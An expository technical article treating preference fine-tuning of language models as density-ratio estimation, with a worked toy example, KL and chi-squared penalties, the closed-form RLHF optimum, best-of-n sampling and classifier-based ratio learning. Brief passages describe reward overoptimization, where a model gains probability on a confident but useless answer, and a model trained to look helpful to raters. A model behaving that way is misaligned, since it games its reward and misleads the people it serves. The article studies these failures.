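# Preference fine-tuning as density-ratio estimation over a base model's outputs

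## Base models, preference data and density ratios

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in the training of language models. By the time it begins, the model can usually answer questions in fluent text. People or other models compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and training then makes answers like the marked ones more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

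Preference tuning changes the probability that a model assigns to each possible response. The probability after tuning divided by the probability before is what statisticians call a density ratio. Preference tuning can therefore be treated as density-ratio estimation, which statisticians had studied for years before it was applied to language models. The known ways that density-ratio estimation fails can then be used to predict how language models will behave.

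### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

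$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions, and papers on preference tuning often call the model the policy. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. For long responses the product becomes very small, about 4 in $10^{20}$ for 200 tokens at 0.8 each, so programmers add logarithms instead of multiplying.

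Pretraining initially sets these probabilities. Developers take a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of each next token in it. The resulting base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy.

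Supervised fine-tuning fixes most of that. The training rule stays the same, but the data are prompts paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count toward the loss. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Tülu 3, an open model whose recipe Lambert describes, used about a million examples, most of them machine-written.

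Preference tuning usually starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned. Developers keep a frozen copy of that model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train another copy, which becomes the tuned model $\pi$. The base model and the reference model are therefore usually different, and how much they differ depends on the training recipe. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of six open-weight base models, lists several recipes whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. Apertus 1.5 goes through supervised fine-tuning and then a round of reinforcement learning before its preference stage. One branch of OLMo 3 skips supervised fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

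Real models have too many possible responses to list, so this example uses a toy reference model. For a single prompt, it has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01.

### Comparisons and rewards

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which one a judge preferred. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, whose labelling work included ranking several outputs for the same prompt. Each ranking gives several pairwise comparisons. Most of the outputs came from models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so the comparisons mostly covered the kind of text that the reference model already produced.

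The judgement is relative. Lambert points out that one response can win even when both are wrong. Some interfaces let the judge mark how much better the winner is on a five- or eight-point scale, but training often reduces this to a win or loss.

Getting from wins and losses to a score takes an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward $r$, and

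$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring $y_1$ equal its reward minus the other response's reward. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the absolute level of the reward.

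This assumption is convenient but quite strong. With one number per response, preferences cannot form a cycle, but Lambert warns that the preferences people report may. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) places Bradley-Terry among the random utility models, in which the judge perceives each reward with some random noise. In Bradley-Terry, that noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, but noise in human judgments is not guaranteed to do so.

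A reward model is a network that learns $r$ from the comparisons. Developers typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number. They then minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the data, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss; if it scores the rejected one 2 points higher, the comparison adds 2.13. In newer stages of training, for mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer often takes the reward model's place.

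Either way, the resulting score is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that the score is meant to measure, which nobody can observe directly. In the toy case, let the proxy rewards of A, B, C and D be 0, 1, 2 and 4. The first three match the true rewards, but D's true reward is 0. D could be a long, confident answer with nothing useful in it, a kind of response that Lambert lists among the typical ways to score well without helping anyone. D should beat C in 88% of comparisons under the proxy rewards, but in 12% under the true rewards.

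### The density ratio

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the density ratio of the tuned model to the reference model is

$$w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that tuning left the response as likely as it was. Suppose that tuning lifts D from 0.01 to 0.20 and that the other three shrink in proportion to make room:

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Tuned probability | Density ratio |
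|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.485 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.242 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 | 2 | 0.073 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | 0 | 0.200 | 20 |

D's ratio is 20. A ratio this large can come from small changes to the probability of each token, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and its ratio is the product of the token ratios. If the probability of each token in a 200-token response rises by 2%, the whole response becomes about 52 times as likely.

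The ratio has uses well outside machine learning, because it converts averages under one distribution into averages under another:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[g(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[w(y)\, g(y)]$$

for any quantity $g$ of interest. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, trace this one device through molecular simulation, climate attribution and ecology as well as language-model training, where the two distributions are the reference model and the trained one.

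It only works where the denominator is not zero. The support of a distribution is the set of responses to which it gives non-zero probability:

$$\operatorname{supp}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \{\, y : \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) > 0 \,\}.$$

If the tuned model gives probability to a response outside the reference model's support, the density ratio is undefined there. Chen and colleagues distinguish this case from thin overlap, where the ratio is defined everywhere but unbounded. In theory, a language model avoids the first problem because its standard output layer gives every token nonzero probability. But in practice the relevant support is the effective support, the set of responses that appear in a sample of realistic size. For example, a sample of ten responses from the toy reference model will miss D about 90% of the time.

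Density-ratio estimation is the task of learning $w$ from samples. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011) reviewed the field in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* and reported that estimating the two densities separately and then dividing does not work well in practice, which is why statisticians developed methods that fit the ratio directly. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) attributes the problem to the division, which magnifies estimation errors, especially where the denominator is close to zero.

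With language models, one can compute both $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ exactly for any given response by multiplying token probabilities, so a tuned model's current ratio is known. The ratio it ought to have, given what the judges prefer, must come from data. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) treats preference tuning as matching the model's ratio to one that the preference data imply. *BSO* (2026) treats safety training the same way.

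### Distance from the reference model

A single response has a ratio; a whole model needs a summary of its ratios. The most common summary is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log density ratio under the tuned model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence from the reference model to the tuned model is zero when the two models agree on every response and positive otherwise. Swapping the models generally changes its value, so it is not a true distance, although people call it one. It is easy to estimate by drawing responses from the tuned model and averaging the tuned model's log-probability minus the reference model's. In the toy case, it is $0.20 \ln 20 + 0.80 \ln 0.81$, or about 0.43.

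RLHF puts the reward and the KL divergence into one objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts and the divergence is averaged over them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm samples responses from the current model, scores them with the reward model and shifts the parameters towards those that scored well. The number $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model. Lifting D to 0.20 raises the average proxy reward in the toy case from 0.52 to 1.19. With $\beta = 1$ the objective rises from 0.52 to 0.76, so the move pays. With $\beta = 2$ the objective drops to 0.33, and it would have been better to leave the model alone. The true reward falls from 0.48 to 0.39 whatever $\beta$ is, and the objective contains no term that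 would register it.

The penalty is nearly as old as the method. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used it to keep the tuned model close to the pretrained one, with $\beta$ either constant or adjusted during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty in 2026. One attraction of the penalty is that the resulting objective has an exact solution, which is a formula for the density ratio.

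KL takes the logarithm of the ratio, and logarithms grow slowly. The chi-squared divergence works with the square instead. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it as

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right];$$

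other authors, Chen and colleagues among them, leave out the factor of one half. For the toy model it is about 1.8. Now suppose that D had started at one in a million instead of one in a hundred and had still ended at 0.20. The KL divergence would go from 0.43 to roughly 2.3, while the chi-squared divergence would go from 1.8 to about 20,000. The relation holds in one direction only: KL never exceeds twice the chi-squared divergence as Huang and colleagues define it, but a small KL puts no ceiling on chi-squared.

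The same authors use a close relative, the coverage coefficient, which is the tuned model's average density ratio:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = 1 + 2 D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient measures how well data drawn from the reference model cover the tuned model's responses. A large value means samples from the reference model carry little information about the tuned model. In the toy case the coefficient is 4.65, and D alone accounts for 4 of that.

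## The tuned model as a reweighted base model

The RLHF objective, average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, has an exact solution for each prompt:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To build the best possible tuned model, multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. That total, $Z$, is the normalizer. It depends on the prompt but not on the response. Dividing both sides by the reference probability gives the density ratio that training aims at:

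$$w^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

For a given prompt, the ratio depends only on the response's reward. If two responses have the same reward, ideal tuning multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, even if one was a thousand times as likely as the other under the base model.

### Why this is the optimum

The proof takes a few lines; Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a compact version. Fix one prompt, drop $x$ from the notation and write the objective as

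$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the optimum:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Now put this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

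The first term is the same for every $\pi$, and the second lowers the objective unless $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the maximum is $\beta \log Z$, and only $\pi^*$ attains it. This requires a finite $Z$, which is guaranteed if the rewards have an upper limit. The full objective averages over prompts, so a model that could set its probabilities separately for each prompt would maximize it by matching $\pi^*$ on every prompt.

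The same identity shows how far every other model falls below the maximum. With $\beta = 1$, the model that raised D to 0.20 and shrank A, B and C in proportion scored 0.76. The maximum is 0.97, and the difference of 0.21 is the KL divergence between that model and $\pi^*$. Raising the objective is therefore the same as moving towards $\pi^*$, which is why Dymetman prefers to think of this kind of training as matching a target distribution.

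### The four responses, reweighted

For the toy reference model, $Z$ is about 2.63 at $\beta = 1$ and about 37.5 at $\beta = 0.5$.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Probability, $\beta = 1$ | Ratio, $\beta = 1$ | Probability, $\beta = 0.5$ | Ratio, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
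| C | 0.09 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | 0.21 | 21 | 0.79 | 79 |

Halving $\beta$ squares every weight $e^{r/\beta}$, so D's weight rises from 55 to almost 3,000 and D gets most of the probability. A response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, which rises from 0.97 to 1.81. B's reward of 1 is well above the reference model's average of 0.52, but it exceeds only the first of these thresholds, so B gains a little at the larger $\beta$ and loses most of its probability at the smaller one. The average true reward rises from 0.48 in the reference model to 0.82 at the larger $\beta$, then falls to 0.32 at the smaller one, which is a small example of the overoptimization that researchers measure in real training.

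For any two responses the normalizer cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) build their analysis on this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The odds between two outputs change exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they give as an example of a weak penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay the same as in the reference model for any $\beta$, so a correct but unusual solution to a mathematics problem stays unusual relative to the common correct one.

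Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward, but $\pi^*$ doesn't depend on it. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies every weight and $Z$ by the same number, which cancels, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

The effects of repeated tuning add up. If developers tune to the optimum at $\beta = 1$, make the result the new reference model and tune again at $\beta = 1$, they get the model in the $\beta = 0.5$ column of the table. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) prove in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that, in general, $N$ rounds at $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta/N$. A penalty that looks strict in each round can therefore be loose relative to the original model.

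### The normalizer of a real model

With four responses, $Z$ is a sum of four numbers. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{940}$ possible 200-token responses, and computing $Z$ exactly would require the reward of every one.

One could instead estimate $Z$ by sampling, since it is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. Matrenok and colleagues calculated that if the rewards for a prompt followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, this would take about $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, or more than $10^{40}$, at the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$. Rare responses with high rewards supply most of the sum, and a sample of ordinary size contains none of them. In the toy case at $\beta = 0.5$, D contributes 29.8 of the 37.5 total. A sample of ten responses usually misses D, and when it does, the estimate of $Z$ averages 7.8.

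*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) observes that a target defined this way can score a finished text but cannot directly generate one, because it is not expressed as a chain of next-token probabilities. Computing those probabilities would require a separate normalizer for every partial response.

Training methods get around the problem in several ways. Reinforcement learning never needs $Z$, because $\beta \log Z$ is the same for all candidate models and has no effect on which one is better. Methods that learn from pairs, DPO among them, use differences in reward, from which $Z$ drops out. Matrenok and colleagues instead change the reward. They replace the score of a response by its quantile, the fraction of the reference model's responses that score no higher. For a continuous reward, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever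 the original scores looked like, and the normalizer becomes

$$Z = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,200 and the threshold $\beta \log Z$ is about 0.77, so only the top 23% of the reference model's responses should become more likely. At $\beta = 0.01$, only the top 5% should. The largest possible ratio is close to $1/\beta$, so an extreme score can't make the ratio arbitrarily large. However, the quantile discards how much better one response scored than another.

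### Tuning as Bayesian inference

The closed-form solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility accounts for some evidence, then rescales the results to give the posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior.

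They make this precise with a yes-or-no variable $O$. The rewards are shifted so that none is above zero, $\beta$ is set to 1, and $e^{r(y)}$ is the probability that $O$ is "yes" for response $y$. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, $O$ means "inoffensive", and the posterior $p(y \mid O = \text{yes})$ is the reference model's distribution over texts, updated on the text being inoffensive. In the toy model, subtracting 4 from all rewards makes the probability of a "yes" 1.8% for A, 5% for B, 13.5% for C and 100% for D. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities and rescaling reproduces the $\beta = 1$ column. A smaller $\beta$ is equivalent to counting the evidence several times, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the update is as large as if ten independent judges had all said yes.

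The exact posterior cannot be computed in practice, for the same reasons that $Z$ cannot. A common alternative, called variational inference, is to search a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. The identity for $J(\pi)$ shows that RLHF does this, searching over all the distributions that the network can represent. At $\beta = 1$ and with the shifted rewards, the objective is a lower bound on $\log p(O = \text{yes})$, called the evidence lower bound.

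Korbak and colleagues argue that this view has a practical benefit: it lets developers distinguish two kinds of mistake. The target may be wrong because the reward fails to capture what people want, or training may fail to reach a good target. Developers could in principle test a target with a slow sampling method before paying to train a model on it.

They acknowledge that the Bayesian picture does not predict an earlier experimental finding that the average reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. It also offers little help in choosing $\beta$.

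### Distribution collapse

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain why the objective includes the penalty. Without it, the objective is just the average reward, which is highest when all the probability is on the output with the highest reward. In the toy model, any probability left on C lowers the average, so training keeps removing it until the model answers D every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse.

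Neither a better reward nor better exploration prevents this collapse. Without a penalty, the optimal model outputs C every time even with the true rewards, and a more thorough search doesn't change that optimum. Korbak and colleagues cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which maximizing a reward made text less fluent or more repetitive. They also note that distribution matching works without reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning collapses if it has no target distribution, so they attribute RLHF's success to the matching.

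It is debatable whether collapse is bad in itself. If the reward were exactly right, a model that always gave the best answer would lose nothing, and a developer who wanted variety could reward it. Korbak and colleagues concede that for a translation or a summary, one may care only about the best output. But they argue that a full distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that a language model's most probable output is often poor. Their argument is fairly convincing for current rewards, which are proxies, but weaker as a claim about what an ideal system should do.

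They also overstate what the penalty achieves. The posterior is spread out only if $\beta$ is large enough relative to the rewards. At $\beta = 0.25$, the toy model's exact optimum gives D a probability of 99.7%. GX-Chen and colleagues' central point is that a weak penalty leaves the target itself concentrated on a few responses, so even a perfect training algorithm would produce a collapsed model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to the average-reward term, which the KL term only opposes. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that, in planning tasks, the variety of outputs kept falling throughout training unless there was a KL term. Adding the term preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy, a tradeoff that was worthwhile only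 if the base model was already reasonably capable.

If the target is the problem, we can change it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes raising the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to make them as likely as the common good ones. If B and C were both correct and had equal rewards, C would need a bonus of $\beta \log(0.30/0.09)$, or about $1.2\beta$, to become as likely as B.

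### Tuning as conditioning a predictor

Some alignment researchers interpret preference tuning as conditioning. On this view, the tuned model still predicts text, as the base model does, but its predictions are conditional on an added assumption, such as that a human judge would approve of the text.

The reading is most exact for a pass-or-fail reward, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Many models always pass, and they all have the same average reward, whether they repeat a single correct answer or give all of them. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $\pi^*$ approaches the reference model conditioned on passing, which is the always-passing distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. If only B and C passed in the toy case, their probabilities would approach 0.77 and 0.23, the same proportion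 as in the reference model. The KL divergence would approach $-\log 0.39$, or 0.94.

For a positive $\beta$, the conditioning is partial, to a degree that depends on how often the reference model already passes. Dymetman calculates that an optimum with 90% passes requires $\beta \approx 0.23$ if the reference model passes 10% of the time, but $\beta \approx 0.45$ if it passes half the time. The same $\beta$ may therefore produce quite different results with different reference models.

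Many conditions fit the same feedback, which is a problem for this reading. If raters reward helpful answers, conditioning on a helpful author would make those answers more likely, but so would conditioning on an author who wants to look helpful to a rater. The two conditions can agree on almost every rated response and still disagree on a new prompt where the answer that looks most helpful isn't the most helpful one. The closed-form solution doesn't resolve this, because it fixes the probabilities only where the reward has a value. Training supplies rewards only for the responses it samples, so the probabilities of other responses depend on how the network generalizes.

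Some rewards suit this reading better than others. If the reward is the log of an estimated probability that the response has some definite property, the condition is at least clear in principle. A reward based on how much a rater liked the response is harder to turn into a condition, since ratings may reflect quality, flattery or length. Bounding the reward also limits the size of the update, because with rewards between 0 and $R$, no density ratio can exceed $e^{R/\beta}$.

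### Reweighting without training

Rejection sampling reweights the reference model without any training. It draws a response from the reference model, accepts it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The accepted responses follow $\pi^*$ exactly. Filtering out offensive outputs and trying again is a simple version in which the acceptance probability is either 0 or 1. In the toy case at $\beta = 1$, the acceptance probabilities are the 1.8%, 5%, 13.5% and 100% from the Bayesian example, and the procedure accepts about one draw in 21. At $\beta = 0.5$ it accepts one in 79. These numbers match D's density ratios in the table because the average number of draws needed always equals the largest density ratio. For a real model that ratio can be enormous, which is one reason to train instead.

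Best-of-n sampling is simpler and more common. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model, scores all of them and returns the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution of the result when no two responses have the same reward:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a reference response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. $F(y)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ draws score no higher than $y$, and subtracting $F^-(y)^n$ leaves the cases in which $y$ is the best.

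Best-of-n can only return $y$ if at least one of the $n$ draws is $y$, which has probability at most $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The density ratio is therefore at most $n$, however high the reward. In the toy model, best-of-10 returns A, B, C and D with probabilities of about 0.01, 0.34, 0.56 and 0.10. D's ratio is 9.6, compared with 79 for the exponential reweighting at $\beta = 0.5$. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so raising D's proxy reward from 4 to 400 would not change these probabilities.

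The KL divergence has a limit too:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 10$ the bound is 1.40, and the toy model's actual divergence is 1.25. Several earlier papers had treated the bound as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues disproved that with a model that has two equally likely outputs. Its divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, but the bound grows without limit as $n$ increases. The bound is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the $n$ draws almost never repeat, which is typical of long text.

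### Where training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that training can reach any distribution. A language model has a fixed architecture and may be unable to represent $\pi^*$.

Dymetman built an example small enough to compute exactly. There are three tokens and 27 sequences of length three, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The tuned model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third. The ideal target spreads its probability over all nine passing sequences. As $\beta$ fell, the trained model came to pass by repeating one token three times. At $\beta = 0.2$, 97% of its probability was on the three sequences of that kind, and at $\beta = 0.1$, 97% was on just one of them. Another setting of the network's parameters was almost twice as close to the target by total variation distance,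 a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, but it passed less often, and with a small $\beta$ the pass rate outweighs everything else.

Even a network that can represent the target may fail to reach it. Dymetman repeated the experiment with a model conditioned on both previous tokens, and gradient training still collapsed at small $\beta$. The example is tiny, and Dymetman calls the general argument a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, but the argument fits observations from large models. In experiments with reinforcement learning on language models, *ARMOR* (2026) found that a larger $\beta$ sharply reduced the penalized KL divergence, but the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference model's responses, fell much more slowly. The tuned models stayed close to the reference model in the responses they wrote, but they had largely stopped writing some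 responses that the reference model would have written.

Shared parameters cause a different kind of departure. In the toy model one can change D alone because each response has its own probability, but every update to a network also changes responses that no one has rated. Matrenok and colleagues saw this when they trained on the reference model's own samples. Most of those samples fell below the threshold $\beta \log Z$, so training lowered their probabilities and shifted probability to other responses, depending on how the network generalized. Often these responses were better, and their best result in general chat came at the very small $\beta$ of 0.0003. But with small $\beta$ they also saw quick early gains followed by sharp declines, which they attribute to the accumulation of these uncontrolled shifts. They recommend a few rounds at a larger $\beta$ with fresh samples in between.

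Some widely used algorithms may not have $\pi^*$ as their target. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same prompt. Dymetman treats it as an instance of the KL-penalized objective. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) disputes this and derives a different rule for combining the reward and the reference model. Under that rule, the penalty counts less the more a model concentrates on one output. If this is right, the exponential formula is only a rough guide to models trained with GRPO, and it overstates the protection the penalty gives. Other developers drop the KL penalty altogether, and then the formula does not apply.

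A more basic complaint is that nobody has shown that this objective is the right one. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, later retitled *Beyond RLHF* (2025), argue that existing guarantees prove convergence to the optimum of the RLHF objective, so using them to defend that objective is circular. They add that in most of statistics, a penalty that pulls towards a starting guess should weaken as data accumulate. Here, if the penalty's weight $\beta$ shrinks, the model collapses onto the highest-reward response, but if $\beta$ stays fixed, the model remains tied to its reference model however much preference data it is trained on.

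Their alternative starts from an ideal language model and assumes that judges tend to prefer whichever response that model is more likely to give. The log-odds of a preference then equal $\gamma$ times the difference in log-probability, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. This leads to an objective close to RLHF's, with an added term, weighted by $\gamma$, that rewards spread-out distributions. The optimum becomes

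$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\, e^{r(y)/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

As $\beta$ goes to zero, the reference model's influence on the distribution disappears, but the distribution stays spread out. Yun and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, the trained model converges to the ideal one as the number of comparisons grows.

The correction depends heavily on this assumption, though. A long response has a tiny probability under almost any model, so judges who followed this rule would tend to favour short answers unless $\gamma$ were very small. The correction has also made little difference in practice so far. *Beyond RLHF* reports that, on a summarization task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the corrected method's summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, compared with 82% for ordinary RLHF. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures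 were 73% and 72%.

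## Learning the ratio from human comparisons

Computing the ideal density ratio from the closed-form solution requires rewards, but developers have human comparisons instead. They can fit the ratio directly to these comparisons, usually with a classifier, without first fitting a reward model.

### A classifier learns a log density ratio

Take equal numbers of samples from two distributions, $p_{\text{nu}}$ for the numerator and $p_{\text{de}}$ for the denominator. Shuffle them and train a classifier to guess which distribution each sample came from. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier outputs

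$$P(\text{nu} \mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{nu}}(y)}{p_{\text{nu}}(y) + p_{\text{de}}(y)}.$$

The odds are then $p_{\text{nu}}(y)/p_{\text{de}}(y)$, so the classifier's log-odds equal the log density ratio. Unequal sample sizes only add a constant. *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, by Menon and Ong, describes this link for class-probability estimators in general. In the toy case, the data would contain equal numbers of responses from the reference model and from the model that lifted D to 0.20. Given a D, the ideal classifier would assign about 95% probability to the tuned model, which is odds of 20 to 1 and matches D's density ratio of 20.

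Logistic regression is the standard way to train such a classifier. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori showed that it belongs to a larger family of methods that all minimize a Bregman divergence. Pick a strictly convex function $h$, write $r^*$ for the true ratio and $r$ for the estimate, and minimize

$$D_h(r^* \,\|\, r) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{de}}}\big[h(r^*) - h(r) - h'(r)(r^* - r)\big].$$

The bracket is the gap between the curve $h$ and its tangent at $r$, measured at $r^*$. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents, so the gap is zero only when $r = r^*$.

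The formula contains the unknown $r^*$, but training can do without it. The term $h(r^*)$ doesn't depend on the estimate, and averaging $h'(r)\,r^*$ over the denominator's samples is the same as averaging $h'(r)$ over the numerator's. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{de}}}\big[h'(r)\,r - h(r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{nu}}}\big[h'(r)\big],$$

which needs only samples from both sides. Three choices of $h$ give logistic regression, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) and least-squares importance fitting (LSIF):

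| Method | $h(r)$ | Loss, up to a constant | Penalty for estimating 1 when the ratio is 2 | Penalty for estimating 10 when the ratio is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | $r \log r - (1+r)\log(1+r)$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{de}}[\log(1+r)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{nu}}[\log(1+1/r)]$ | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| KLIEP | $r \log r - r$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{de}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{nu}}[\log r]$ | 0.39 | 3.9 |
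| LSIF | $(r-1)^2$ | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{de}}[r^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{nu}}[r]$ | 1 | 100 |

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all three methods find the same ratio. With limited data or a less flexible model, their estimates can differ because they penalize errors differently. Both penalty columns show the penalty for estimating half the true ratio. The penalty at the larger ratio is 100 times the penalty at the smaller one for least squares, 10 times for KLIEP, and less than twice for logistic regression.

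### From the closed form to DPO

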